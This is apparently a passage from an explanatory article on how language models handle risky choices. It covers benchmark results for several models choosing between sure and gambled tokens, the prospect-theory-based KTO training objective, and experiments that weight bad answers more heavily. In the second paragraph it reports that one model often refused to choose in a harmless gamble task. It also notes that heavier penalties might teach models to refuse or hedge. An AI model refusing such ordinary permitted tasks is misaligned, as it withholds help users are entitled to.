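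The newest models show no general trend towards caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, OpenAI's models chose between a sure amount of game tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount they valued as highly as the gamble was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a risk-neutral model might switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, which would give a score of 9.49.

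Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than the other leading models, and its choices depended more on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 was more extreme and often refused to choose, which is different from preferring the safe amount. Developers train all these models to be helpful and avoid harm, so this training does not inevitably make a model cautious about gambles. Its effect may depend on the training examples, or later training in reasoning may override it. Neither comparison isolates the cause, and the token gamble could not reveal loss aversion because it involved no possible losses.

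### A training objective borrowed from prospect theory

If training data can make a model cautious by accident, the formula that scores its answers might too. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a post-training method whose formula adapts prospect theory's value function. It needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers.

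For each answer, r measures how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model's answers have shifted overall. The value of an answer is

λ_D × σ(k(r − z₀)) if it is good

λ_U × σ(k(z₀ − r)) if it is bad

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and k controls how quickly it levels off. Training raises the total value by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The S-shape replaces the powers in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, which caused numerical problems, but keeps the diminishing sensitivity to large gains and losses.

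The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion coefficient, and both are normally 1. With k at 0.1 and z₀ at zero, doubling the probability of a good answer then raises its value from 0.500 to 0.517, and halving the probability of a bad answer raises its value by the same amount. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization is therefore not loss averse by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues even recommend giving good answers up to 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones, where total weight is the weight per answer multiplied by the number of answers.

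Giving bad answers twice the weight of good ones in training, roughly the traditional estimate of how people weigh losses against gains, made the model worse at reasoning. Compared with equal weights, its score fell from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics problems. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that extra weight on bad answers may still be useful where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing abusive language.

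In this formula, a "loss" means becoming more likely to give an answer labelled bad, not losing money in a gamble. If the training data label "accept the $6 coin" as the good answer, the model learns to accept, however heavily the formula penalises bad answers. The trading agent is different because its programmers multiplied its financial losses, which changed its reward for the outcomes of its own bets.

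The same distinction applies to other methods framed in terms of risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier "risk-averse" form of RLHF that concentrates on the lowest-scoring answers to make rare harmful answers less common. A model trained this way could avoid abusive replies and still accept every favourable bet.

Results with DPO provide some indirect evidence that the training labels affect attitudes to risk more than the formula does. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO's implied value function is also steeper for losses than for gains. Yet when Liu and colleagues used DPO, the estimated λ rose for cautious personas and fell for risk-loving ones, in line with the statements the training favoured.

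No published experiment appears to have tested whether a loss-averse training objective makes a model's own choices loss averse. Such an objective could have an indirect effect if heavier penalties for bad answers taught a model to refuse or hedge more often. That habit might carry over to gambles, as Mistral's caution apparently did. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same answers, none of them about gambling, and varying only the ratio of λ_U to λ_D. They would then offer each copy mixed gambles and versions with no possible loss.
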